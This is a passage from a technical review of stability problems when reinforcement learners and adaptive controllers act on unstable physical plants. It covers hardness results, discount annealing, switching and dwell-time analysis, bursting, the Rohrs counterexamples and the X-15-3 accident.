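Value iteration takes this shortcut all the time. It never evaluates a controller fully, and instead updates the estimate once, assuming the best action, before it picks the next controller. With the same cheap deviations, no discount and a starting estimate of zero, the estimates and the gains they imply are:

| Controller | Value estimate | Gain | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.200 |
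| 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.188 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 1.172 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 1.149 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 1.121 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 1.086 |
| 7 | 0.147 | 0.154 | 1.046 |
| 8 | 0.195 | 0.196 | 1.004 |
| 9 | 0.245 | 0.236 | 0.964 |

The first eight controllers are unstable, although the sequence converges to the optimal gain of 0.384. The nth controller is the best choice for a plant that will stop after n steps, and when deviations are penalised lightly, a plant that will stop soon does not justify much control effort. These controllers do no harm in a computer, but on a real plant, using the eight in turn for one step each would multiply the deviation by about 2.5 in total, and using each for 20 steps to collect data would multiply it by about 60 million. Starting from a high estimate avoids this, because the estimates then fall towards their final value of 0.471 and stay above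 0.2, the level below which the controller is unstable.

This problem is milder but more persistent in an actor–critic learner like the one Kretchmar used. The critic's estimate changes gradually while the actor follows it. On the one-state plant, the actor's update pushes the gain towards 1.2p/(1 + p), where p is the critic's current estimate. Suppose the actor begins at a stable gain of 0.25 and the critic's estimate has reached only 0.1. The actor then moves towards 0.109 and leaves the stable range, although its update is correct for that estimate.

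The critic eventually corrects this. If the gain has fallen to 0.15, the deviation grows by 5 percent per step, and the costs grow with it. A full update replaces the critic's estimate with the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of the next state. Three such updates raise p from 0.1 to 0.143, 0.190 and then 0.242, at which point the actor is moving towards a stable gain again. The final controller is then good, and the plant is unstable only while the critic corrects its estimate. Real critics move only a small part of the way to the new estimate at each step. A critic that moved 1 percent of the way would need about 210 steps to raise p to 0.2. With the gain held at 0.15, the deviation would grow nearly 30,000-fold in that time.

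This may explain the limit cycle in Kretchmar's spring experiment, though the snapshot of the actor's weights does not settle the question. It suggests letting the critic learn the value of a trusted controller before the actor starts to change. That learning takes longest near the edge of stability, where it matters most, because disturbances there last a long time and their full effect on the return is slow to appear.

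### Small changes in a network's weights

So far the learner has adjusted the gain directly. With a neural network, it adjusts weights instead, and the same change in the weights can alter the controller a little or a lot. In the simplest case, the gain is the product of two weights, k = vw, as in a network with one linear hidden unit. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 2.5 and 0.1, or 5 and 0.05 all give a gain of 0.25, so the three networks control the plant identically. One gradient step, with the step size of 0.001 that was safe before, changes their gains to 0.36, 1.56 and 5.44, which makes the third highly unstable.

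The multiplication makes the change in gain roughly v² + w² times as large as it would be if the learner adjusted k directly. This factor is 0.5 for the first network and 25 for the third. Before the update, no test on the plant could have distinguished the controllers, so good past performance does not establish that the next small update is safe.

*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) analyses this effect for a one-state plant whose controller is a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones. The analysis has to track both how the multiplier changes during training and which units switch on or off. It proves that training keeps the loop stable with high probability and converges to the optimal gains if the starting weights are within a certain range, the network is wide enough and the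 step sizes are suitable. The proof needs these conditions even for a one-state plant whose best controller is known, which suggests that a similar guarantee for larger networks on nonlinear plants is still far off.

For those, the evidence comes from experiments on simulated tasks. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan and colleagues (2022) plotted how the expected reward changes as a policy's weights move along the policy gradient. They found cliffs, where the reward drops suddenly, in many popular test environments. An older actor–critic algorithm often went over them, while PPO tended to avoid them. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn and colleagues (2023) studied continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor torques. They found that common algorithms pass through regions where a single update can lead to very different returns, and that policies with similar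 average returns can differ greatly in how prone they are to failing after an update. They also found paths through the weights that led to more reliable policies.

Both studies measured reward, and a sudden drop in reward does not prove that the loop is unstable. A walking robot that trips once and a motor that keeps oscillating can both score badly. The results do show that a small change to the weights can ruin a working policy.

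Song and colleagues saw a collapse of this kind in the peg task when they made the networks larger. With three layers of 256 units, PPO reached its usual score and then suddenly failed at about episode 2,000. The version with a stability constraint still learned at that size, and at 512 units per layer it learned after they shrank its value network. They interpret the collapse as overfitting to the small share of unstable behaviour. It could also have happened because the updates changed the controller's output too much. They had tuned the training settings for networks of 32 units per layer, and at a fixed learning rate, an update usually changes the output of a wider network more. Retuning the learning rate for each width would help distinguish the two explanations.

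## Learning without a stabilising controller to start from

Most of the guarantees in the previous section assume a controller that already stabilises the plant. In *MAD*, Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) construct policies that keep the loop stable throughout training, but only for plants that are already stable, either by themselves or under another controller. They point out that a policy with random initial weights may destabilise the plant and disrupt the learning. An engineer with an unstable plant and no stabilising controller has to find one while the plant's state grows.

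### Growth while the learner collects data

On the one-state plant from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), an uncontrolled deviation grows 38-fold in 20 steps and 9,100-fold in 50. If it starts at 0.1 and the plant breaks at 1, the learner has 12 steps. (The figures for this plant, and those put into the bounds below, are again not from the works cited.) That is plenty here, because without noise two steps are enough to determine both the growth factor and the strength of the actuator. But *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that identifying a whole plant from one run takes at least as many samples as the plant has state variables. In a plant with 20 state variables and the same growth rate, a deviation would grow 38-fold before the learner had a complete model.

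Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that on some plants no learner can prevent the state from growing exponentially at first. They draw the plant's matrix at random and give each of its d state variables a separate actuator. There is no noise, and an engineer who knew the matrix could bring the state to zero in one step. The learner has only a single uninterrupted run. At each step, it observes how the plant responds in the directions the state and input have taken so far, but part of the next state points in a new direction. The learner cannot predict the plant's effect on that part, so it cannot cancel that effect. With high probability, the squared size of the unpredictable part at least doubles at every step for the first d/8 steps. With 160 state variables, the squared deviation reaches at least 2¹⁹, about 520,000, in 20 steps.

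These plants are so unstable that, with the constants in the proof, a typical deviation grows about sixfold in one uncontrolled step. By the theorem, every learner does this badly on at least one plant, but other plants may be much easier. The theorem does not cover a learner that can stop the plant and restart it.

It also does not rule out eventual success. In *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Werbos argued that a critic that converges to the correct long-run cost would stabilise any controllable linear plant, although he found that the usual training rule does not always converge. His argument applies after the critic converges, and before then a plant could still undergo the enormous deviations that Chen and Hazan describe.

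### Plants that look almost the same

A plant can also be hard to stabilise when its state barely grows. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) consider a chain of n state variables with one actuator at the far end. The input moves along the chain by one variable per step, and each link multiplies it by μ, a number below 1. The first variable keeps its value from step to step, apart from random disturbances and whatever arrives through the chain. If two such plants differ only in the sign of the last link, a gain that stabilises one destabilises the other, so the learner has to find out the sign.

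With ten variables and μ = 0.5, an input of 1 moves the first variable by about a thousandth, while the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1. The proof gives a minimum number of samples,

N ≥ (1/2σ²) (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² log(1/3δ),

where σ² is the average squared input, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and κ, the controllability index, is the number of steps that inputs need to reach every state variable. For σ = 1 and a 5 percent failure rate, the minimum is about 240 samples with five variables and 250,000 with ten. Over 250,000 steps, the first variable would typically drift to about 500 if nothing corrected it.

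The result depends on limited input energy and weak links. Inputs ten times as large would reduce the minimum number of samples a hundredfold. The hard example also has disturbances that act only on the first variable, and the states of plants in the class do not grow exponentially without input. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples is at most exponential in κ, provided the links are not arbitrarily weak. A plant with an actuator for every state variable has κ = 1 and needs few samples. Chen and Hazan's plant is of this kind, so its difficulty comes entirely from what happens to the state while the learner collects those samples.

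*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two plants that combine both problems. In both, the first variable grows exponentially and disturbances act on every variable, but in one the input also acts slightly on the first variable directly. With five variables, growth of 20 percent per step, links of 0.05 and a direct effect of 0.0625, no single gain stabilises both plants. Yet their data are so similar that a learner needs at least 970 samples to tell them apart correctly 95 percent of the time, if inputs and disturbances have the same variance. In 970 uncontrolled steps, a deviation would grow by a factor of more than 10⁷⁶, so no machine could supply these data in one run.

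But the bound applies only to controllers that respond to the present state. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) shows that a controller with memory can stabilise both of these plants, so the learner would not have to tell them apart. No linear controller, even one with memory, can stabilise both plants in an unstable version of the pair that differs in sign.

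### Discount annealing

*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) uses discounting, which can hide instability, to start learning without a stabilising controller. A heavy enough discount gives even an uncontrolled plant a finite cost, so gradient descent can begin at a gain of zero. For a linear plant, discounting the cost by a factor γ per step is equivalent to keeping the ordinary cost and damping the plant by multiplying its next state by √γ at every step.

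On the one-state plant, γ must start below 1/1.2², or 0.69. The learner runs gradient descent until the cost is close to the best possible for that γ. It then keeps the gain fixed and raises γ until the cost is 2.5 to 8 times as high. Because the cost is still finite, the gain stabilises the new, less damped plant, and gradient descent can start again from that gain. The learner repeats this until γ reaches 1.

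With the cost x² + 10u² and a starting γ of 0.5, the learner first reaches the unstable gain of 0.144 from the previous section. Raising γ to 0.8 increases that gain's cost about fourfold, which is within the permitted range. The best gain for γ = 0.8 is 0.356, which stabilises the real plant. The learner can then set γ to 1 and finish at a gain of 0.488. Perdomo and colleagues prove that no fixed choice of cost weights and initial discount lets the learner stabilise every plant by solving only the first problem.

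They also prove that the method finds a stabilising controller for any linear plant that has one, given sufficiently accurate costs and gradients. Their upper bound on the number of rounds grows with the fourth power of the optimal cost. In the example, the bound is about 98,000 rounds, but the method needed only two increases of γ.

The trials would be hard on a machine. At zero gain and γ = 0.5, a trial needs 14 steps to capture 99 percent of the discounted cost, and in that time the real deviation grows 13-fold. At a gain of 0.144 and γ = 0.8, it needs 40 steps, and the deviation grows about ninefold. Each gradient estimate takes many trials, and the plant must be reset after every one. On a nonlinear plant, the discounted cost no longer matches that of a damped plant, so the method needs runs in which something shrinks the state after every step. A simulator can do this, but Perdomo and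 colleagues acknowledge that a physical plant may not allow it.

Their experiment used a simulated cart balancing a pole. In all 20 trials, the method found a stabilising controller within nine rounds. Each cost estimate averaged 5,000 runs of 50 seconds, and each round had 200 gradient steps, so a round took a million runs if every step used new ones. They did not try to minimise the amount of simulation, and for small starting deviations 40 gradient steps or 20-second runs were enough. When the starting deviation was about 0.75, some runs diverged even with damping. The gradient was then undefined and learning stopped, much as it did with the mixing vessel.

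Later versions of discount annealing are designed to reduce the work. *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) replaces gradient descent with policy iteration and relaxes the discount by an explicit rule. It proves that this method reaches a stabilising gain in finitely many steps. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (Toso, Ye and Anderson, 2025) first learns which combinations of state variables grow, then applies discount annealing to those alone. This needs much less data when a large plant has only a few unstable modes (independent patterns of motion that grow).

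### Random excitation and a fitted model

A learner that cannot reset the plant has to find a stabilising controller in a single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for this called StabL. At every step, StabL records the state, the input and the next state. From this record it works out a range of plausible models, picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, and applies the best gain for that model. During an initial period it also adds a random signal to the input, because inputs chosen only for low cost may never excite the directions it needs to learn about. It keeps each gain for a minimum time, since frequent changes could make the state grow.

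With high probability, the state stays within a bound of order (n + d)^(n + d) during the early period, where n is the number of state variables and d the number of inputs. That expression is 4 for the one-state plant, 46,656 for four state variables and two inputs, and 10 billion when n + d is 10. Afterwards the state stays within a much smaller bound. The early bound still depends exponentially on the plant's size, which Chen and Hazan proved unavoidable.

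Lale and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 200 steps on each of several plants, including a slightly unstable network and a linear model of a Boeing 747. The table gives the largest size the state reached in each run, averaged over all runs and, separately, over the worst 5 percent.

| Method | Network, all | Network, worst 5% | Boeing, all | Boeing, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StabL | 13 | 22 | 34 | 75 |
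| Best-fit model, fading random signal | 20 | 35 | 46 | 80 |
| Best-fit model, constant random signal | 3,300 | 66,000 | 50 | 78 |
| Optimistic model, no random signal | 9,600 | 180,000 | 1,600 | 22,000 |

Random excitation accounts for most of the difference between StabL and the optimistic method without it. The simpler method with a fading excitation signal came close to StabL, and on the Boeing model their worst runs were almost equal. A first attempt on a real plant would do worse than these figures, because the comparison used the best settings found for each method. A linear aircraft model is accurate only near its operating point, and a state of 75 may be well outside that region.

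Chen and Hazan's algorithm tests one input at a time and makes each test signal large enough to outweigh the lingering effects of the earlier ones. On the network, it would have applied inputs of around 10²⁸, so it was left out. Chen and Hazan leave open whether smaller inputs could give the same guarantee.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

If an operator can stop and reset the plant, the learner can fit its model to recordings of separate runs. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) argues against using a single run for an unstable plant, because the state may diverge before the learner has a stabilising controller. It uses many runs of at most ten sampling intervals each, and proves that the model's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

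Sadeghi Hafshejani and Shirani Faradonbeh (2026), in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization*, simulated an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs. They drove it with random inputs, fitted a model by least squares and computed the LQR gain. The probability that this gain failed to stabilise the reactor fell exponentially with the total observation time. How they divided that time between runs made little difference. For example, ten one-second runs were about as informative as one ten-second run.

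The reactor's fastest unstable mode grows about sevenfold in one second and 400-million-fold in ten. In a ten-second run, the simulated state reached the order of 10¹⁰, which a real reactor would not survive. The results therefore support using short runs wherever resets are possible.

Stronger inputs are a poor substitute for longer observation. In these simulations, raising the input's variance from 1 to 3 helped about as much as doubling the observation time, but matching a fourfold increase in time took a variance of 15, and an eightfold increase would take 255. A strong input dominates the state's response, so the data no longer separate the effect of the state from that of the input. The study does not prove this relation between variance and time. It also found that weaker excitation of a stable mode made the fitted model much less accurate, but the controller succeeded just as often.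 This supports Toso and colleagues' decision to concentrate on the unstable modes.

Learning from existing recordings puts no further strain on the plant, provided the recorded inputs varied enough. The plant is still at risk when the new controller first takes over, because a small share of the fitted gains do not stabilise it.

### Designing from a rough model

An engineer who roughly knows the plant may be able to avoid unstable operation. On the one-state plant, a gain of 1.2 stabilises the plant for every growth factor between 0.2 and 2.2, so an estimate of the growth factor that is off by less than 1 is good enough. The actuator's strength can also be uncertain. If the growth factor is 1.2, one gain can cover actuators whose strengths differ by a factor of up to 11.

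Computing the LQR gain also tolerates large model errors. With the cost x² + u² and a known actuator, any assumed growth factor from about 0.39 to 2.53 gives a gain that stabilises the real plant. Lale and colleagues' proof requires a much more accurate model, to within about 0.00004 for this plant, partly because it covers plants of any size and guarantees a rate of decay as well as stability.

The engineer needs to know which way the actuator pushes. If it might push either way, a gain k multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k in one case and 1.2 + k in the other. These factors add up to 2.4, so they cannot both be below 1. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier prove that a linear controller with memory cannot stabilise both cases either. On a one-state plant, a single nudge would reveal the direction if noise were low, but at the end of Tsiamis and colleagues' chain, finding it takes thousands of samples.

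Memory does allow a rougher model in other respects. One fixed gain can stabilise two unstable candidate plants with the same actuator strength of 1 only if their growth factors differ by less than 2. A controller that also uses the previous state can handle a difference of up to 4. Zeng and colleagues also found in simulation that longer memory lets one controller cover a wider range of actuator strengths. The added memory does not help the standard design method, which looks for one Lyapunov function that works for all the candidate plants. It is not yet known how much memory a given amount of uncertainty requires.

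## Instability caused by changing the controller

A learner that has found a stabilising controller usually keeps improving it, and each improvement changes the controller acting on the plant. Control engineers call a loop statically stable if it is stable with the controller's parameters held fixed, and dynamically stable if it stays stable while learning changes them. A loop can diverge during training even if it is statically stable at every moment.

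The one-state plant from the previous sections cannot show this. Gains between 0.3 and 2.1 all multiply its deviation by a factor between −0.9 and 0.9, so the deviation shrinks in whatever order the learner uses them. With two state variables, a controller can also pass a deviation from one variable to the other, and then the order matters. (The worked examples in this section are again not from the works cited.)

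### Two stable controllers that diverge when alternated

Suppose each state variable has its own control signal. Under controller A, the next x₁ is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and the next x₂ is 0.5x₂, so the closed-loop matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Controller B swaps the roles of the two variables, which gives the transposed matrix. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so every deviation decays to zero under either controller alone.

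But a deviation may grow before it shrinks. If x₂ starts at 1 under controller A, x₁ rises to 2, stays there for another step, and then falls to 1.5, 1 and 0.625. If controller B takes over after the first step, its strong link from x₁ to x₂ raises x₂ to 4.25. Switching back to A then passes this larger deviation to x₁. Each controller would pass a test on its own, but the product of their matrices has an eigenvalue of 4.49, so alternating them multiplies some states by that factor every two steps, or by about three million in 20 steps.

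### A Lyapunov function that all the controllers share

The order of the controllers doesn't matter for stability if one Lyapunov function falls at every step under every controller the learner may use. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that such a common Lyapunov function is necessary and sufficient for stability under arbitrary switching. Alternating controllers A and B makes the state grow when their strong link is above 0.75. Their link is 2, so they cannot have a common Lyapunov function. If it were below 0.75, x₁² + x₂² would fall under both controllers, and the learner could switch at every step without causing instability.

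Requiring every controller to share one Lyapunov function lets the learner update any number of times, but restricts which controllers it can use. Checking a candidate against that function requires a model of the plant, or at least bounds on its behaviour, and the check may exclude the best controller. However, for a linear plant and a quadratic Lyapunov function, the set of permitted gains is convex, unlike the full set of stabilising gains.

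With exact policy iteration on an undiscounted LQR problem, the learner could change controllers at every step without causing instability, even if the controllers share no single Lyapunov function. Each new controller has a future cost no higher than the old one's from any state, so the Lyapunov function based on that cost never jumps upwards when the controller changes. A gradient step lacks this guarantee because it lowers the cost averaged over starting states but may raise it from some of them.

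### Waiting between changes

A learner can also keep each controller long enough for the temporary growth to pass. The minimum time between changes is called the dwell time. If the learner holds A and B for two steps each, the state can still grow by a factor of 4.12 per cycle. The factor falls to 2.28 with three steps, 1.008 with four, which is barely unstable, and 0.39 with five. A dwell time of five steps is enough even if the holds vary in length, because the state vector is at least 37 percent shorter at the end of any hold of five steps or more, although it can more than double during the hold.

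More generally, suppose each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls to at most a fraction ρ of its value at every step. If the new function's value at a change is at most μ times the old one's, the loop is stable when the learner waits longer than

ln μ / ln(1/ρ) steps.

Small updates keep μ close to 1. If an update raises the value by at most 1 percent and the loop removes 5 percent per step, the formula gives a wait of 0.2 steps, so the learner can update at every step. Near the edge of stability, where the loop might remove only 0.1 percent per step, the learner must wait 10 steps after the same update. A fixed update schedule can therefore become unsafe as the controller approaches that edge.

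The wait between controller changes can vary. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with average dwell time, which allows some changes in quick succession if the average interval is long enough. The sequence may even include unstable controllers. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems* (2021) studies pairs of systems, one stable and one unstable, and shows how spending longer in the stable one can compensate for time spent in the other. On the one-state plant, a single step at the optimal gain of 0.794 undoes the growth from 18 steps at the unstable gain of 0.15, provided the plant has not broken during those steps.

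A designer with a model of the plant can calculate how long each controller must run before it is safe to switch to the next. The linear-programming method finds a Lyapunov function for each controller together with a bound on this dwell time, and *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) tightens such bounds by building the function from several quadratic pieces. A learner that does not know the plant can only choose a cautious dwell time, as StabL does when it holds each gain for a minimum time. If the operator resets the plant before every change, no deviation carries over to the next controller, so this kind of instability cannot build up.

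Most of the controllers on the straight line from A to B are unstable, so moving gradually along that line can't replace waiting. A learner that first reduces A's link to zero and then builds up B's passes only through stable controllers.

### Drift and bursting

Adaptive control, a field that began in the 1960s, adjusts controllers for as long as the plant runs, so its researchers encountered these problems long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Many adaptive controllers estimate the plant's parameters from recent data and use the estimates to set their gains. When the plant's inputs and outputs barely change, the data contain little information about those parameters, and a small sensor error can push the estimates away from their true values.

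Suppose the learner on the one-state plant knows the actuator's strength but has to estimate the growth factor, which is 1.2. At each step, it chooses the control signal that would bring the next measurement to zero if its estimate were right, then adds 0.01 times the product of the current and next measurements to the estimate. This rule makes sense when the sensor is accurate. If a deviation keeps its sign, the control was too weak and the estimate should rise, whereas a change of sign means the control was too strong and the estimate should fall.

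If the sensor reads 1 too high, the loop settles at a constant reading of −0.2 even with the correct estimate. Because the reading never changes sign, the learner keeps raising its estimate of how fast the plant grows. The estimate rises by 0.0004 per step at first and more slowly later, reaching 2.2 after about 5,800 steps. During this time the reading shrinks from −0.2 to −0.1, so to an operator the control would seem to be improving.

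The loop is unstable when the estimate is above 2.2, and any slight disturbance then starts an oscillation that changes sign at every step. Once this oscillation is larger than the constant reading, successive measurements have opposite signs, and the learner lowers its estimate. The loop becomes stable again, the oscillation dies away, and the constant reading pushes the estimate back up. The next burst of oscillation comes sooner than the first because the estimate has fallen only slightly below 2.2.

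These bursts stay within a few times the steady reading because the estimate responds at once. If it took 100 steps to respond, an oscillation growing by 5 percent per step would become about 130 times larger in that time.

In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), Brian D. O. Anderson traced such bursts in several widely used estimation algorithms to a lack of information and suggested ways to avoid them. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (1997), Tsakalis constructed a bursting scenario for a wide class of such algorithms and derived a lower bound on how badly they can perform when the data contain too little information. Replacing one estimator in this class with another therefore does not solve the problem.

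Bursts in the plant's output do not prove that the controller's parameters drifted. Åström's slides *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* show irregular bursts in a first-order linear system that does no learning. Its coefficient pulls the state towards zero on average but fluctuates at random. To diagnose a real loop, an engineer would need a record of the parameters as well as the output, to see whether the parameters drifted before the burst.

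### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, several adaptive control algorithms had been proved stable. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, its number of poles minus its number of zeros, which determines how directly the output responds to the input. This assumption fails for real plants because every model leaves out some fast behaviour, such as the flexing of a part or the lag of a sensor. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed how this unmodelled behaviour and ordinary disturbances could make the algorithms unstable.

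The algorithms adjust a parameter by multiplying the tracking error by another signal in the loop and adding up the product over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product has a non-zero average unless the waves are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. For example, an error wave of amplitude 0.1 and a signal wave of amplitude 1, in phase, have an average product of 0.05. At an adaptation rate of 1, the parameter moves by 5 in 100 seconds and keeps moving as long as the waves last. Rohrs and colleagues say that this part of the loop has infinite gain, because the ratio of its output to its input can grow without limit as the run gets longer.

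The matching waves can come from the target or from a disturbance, such as 60 Hz mains hum. If the target contains a frequency at which the plant cannot follow the desired response, the tracking error contains that frequency too. Rohrs and colleagues considered disturbances more worrying, because they can have any frequency and are hard to deal with by adding filters. Even a constant disturbance, like the sensor offset in the bursting example, is enough. With either source, the loop gain can rise until the fast behaviour missing from the model becomes unstable.

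They concluded that the algorithms were likely to be unstable if engineers used them on physical plants exactly as published. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. Their 1985 paper makes a narrower claim, limited to the published algorithms it cites. It supports its account of the instability with heuristic arguments and simulations, and calls for further work on robustness. The problem was not limited to this counterexample. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described slow drift during adaptation as a kind of instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

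### What the repairs cost

One response to these problems was the dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small. In the bursting example, a threshold of 0.25 would have prevented the drift, because the error never exceeds 0.2 while the loop is settled. To set the threshold, the engineer has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the learner ignores real errors below it.

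Projection keeps each parameter within a chosen range. A range of 1.0 to 1.5 would have held the estimate well below 2.2, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the true value. (The next section describes ways to certify such ranges for a network's weights.)

Leakage steadily pulls each parameter towards a default value. This counteracts slow drift, but a poor default can also cause bursts. Suppose the sensor is accurate, the plant is at rest and the estimate loses 0.1 percent of its value per step. After about 1,800 steps, the estimate has fallen from 1.2 to below 0.2, and the controller is too weak to stabilise the plant. The next disturbance grows until it pushes the estimate back up.

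Persistent excitation keeps the plant moving enough to reveal its parameters. In the bursting example, the learner could add a random signal with a standard deviation of 1 to its control input and account for it in its predictions. The average update then settles at an estimate of about 1.24, close to the true value. A signal a fifth as large leaves the estimate at 1.61. The larger signal gives much better protection, but it keeps the plant from ever coming to rest.

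Rohrs and colleagues warn that excitation does not always prevent instability. It can make the ideal adaptive system recover exponentially from errors, which gives the real system some tolerance for disturbances and dynamics missing from the model, but that tolerance may be extremely small. The excitation also has to be mainly at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, because high-frequency signals can cause instability.

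Vernade and colleagues point out that leakage and projection keep the parameters bounded but can leave a regulation error that depends on unknown quantities. They cite a newer dead-zone method that makes the remaining error arbitrarily small even when the plant's parameters are very uncertain. They also note that many adaptive controllers track well without persistent excitation because they learn only what the control task requires. Anderson and Dehghani's *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control* lists bursting and the Rohrs counterexample among the problems that researchers now understand and can mitigate.

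### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15-3, the third of the X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 it broke up during a descent from 266,000 feet, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

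The MH-96 monitored oscillation in the frequency range where instability was expected. It lowered its gains when the oscillation passed a threshold and raised them when it detected none. Its designers wanted the highest gain that the aircraft could tolerate at every speed and altitude, so the system operated near the limit of stability by design. It generally worked well. Pilots rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with ordinary control systems, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

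*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the accident. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Instrument warning lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. The aircraft drifted slowly to the right. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

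The adaptive controller therefore contributed most clearly to the end of the flight. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the structural loads from this limit cycle, and note that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. They think Adams could probably have prevented the limit cycle by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. They also list the MH-96's adaptive gain control as a contributing factor, because its design allowed a fault in the system to interfere with the pilot's control.

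Much else had gone wrong before the spin. Management had not required environmental tests of the experiment that arced. The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams, whose workload was extremely high, seems to have mistaken one for the other. Ground controllers had clear signs of trouble but told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the faults appeared.

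Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the MH-96 and the aircraft's dynamics might have interacted. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation in which the right-hand control surface suddenly lost 80 percent of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, entered a spin and dived, and the adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not recover from the spin, and it did not rock its wings excessively during the planned wing-rocking manoeuvre.

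The simulation shows that one fault could have led to most of these events, but not that it did. Dydek and colleagues say the real electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, which is hard to reconcile with a surface losing 80 percent of its effectiveness. They also used an automatic outer controller in place of a pilot, so the simulation did not include the misread display or the advice from the ground.

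Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combined a baseline controller, adjusted for different flight conditions, with adaptive parameters. It adapted to the error between the aircraft and a reference model, excluding the part caused by control surfaces reaching their limits, so that it would not adapt to a shortage of control power. In simulation, this controller recovered from the same fault. Dydek and colleagues claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with it, but one simulated fault cannot show this. Their saturation model limits how far the surfaces move but not how fast. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) covers both limits with a method that guarantees bounded motion under its assumptions, and tests it in three flight simulations.

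### What carries over to reinforcement learners

The results on switching apply directly to reinforcement learning because they do not depend on why a controller changes. An actor that alternated between controllers A and B would destabilise the plant even if every update lowered its estimate of the cost. However, Kretchmar's and Knight's unstable runs provide no evidence of how often weight changes alone destabilise a learned controller, because their loops stayed unstable with the weights frozen.

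Reinforcement learning also needs informative data. According to Anderson's 2005 review, a model identified under one controller is valid only for a restricted range of other controllers, so a large change based on that model can introduce instability. This applies to any learner that computes its next controller from data collected under the current one. Reinforcement learners often add random exploration to their actions, which provides some excitation, but an engineer may reduce it as the controller improves. The plant's signals then vary little while the learner continues to update.

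Storing old data helps only for a while. The actor–critic learner that Vernade and colleagues use keeps only its latest 100,000 samples. On a plant that produces 500 samples per second, 200 seconds of quiet running would replace every sample from the more informative period. Common optimisers such as Adam may add to the problem. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients do not necessarily produce small updates. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weak but consistent error could move a weight by about 0.3 in 1,000 updates.

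This is a plausible route to bursting in an actor–critic learner, but none of the studies described here demonstrates it. The proofs of Rohrs and colleagues concern particular adaptive laws, and a neural critic updates its weights differently. The X-15-3 accident is an even looser comparison, because the MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule and did not estimate long-run cost or explore. The accident does show what can happen when a system raises its gains until it detects oscillation and a fault then changes the plant.

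### A fixed policy with an adaptive inner loop

If continued learning could destabilize the plant, an engineer can stop it before deployment and use a simpler controller to handle changes in the plant. In their 2026 tutorial, Vernade and colleagues combine a fixed learned policy with model-reference adaptive control, which adjusts a controller so that the plant responds like a chosen reference model. They tested this combination on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with six joints.

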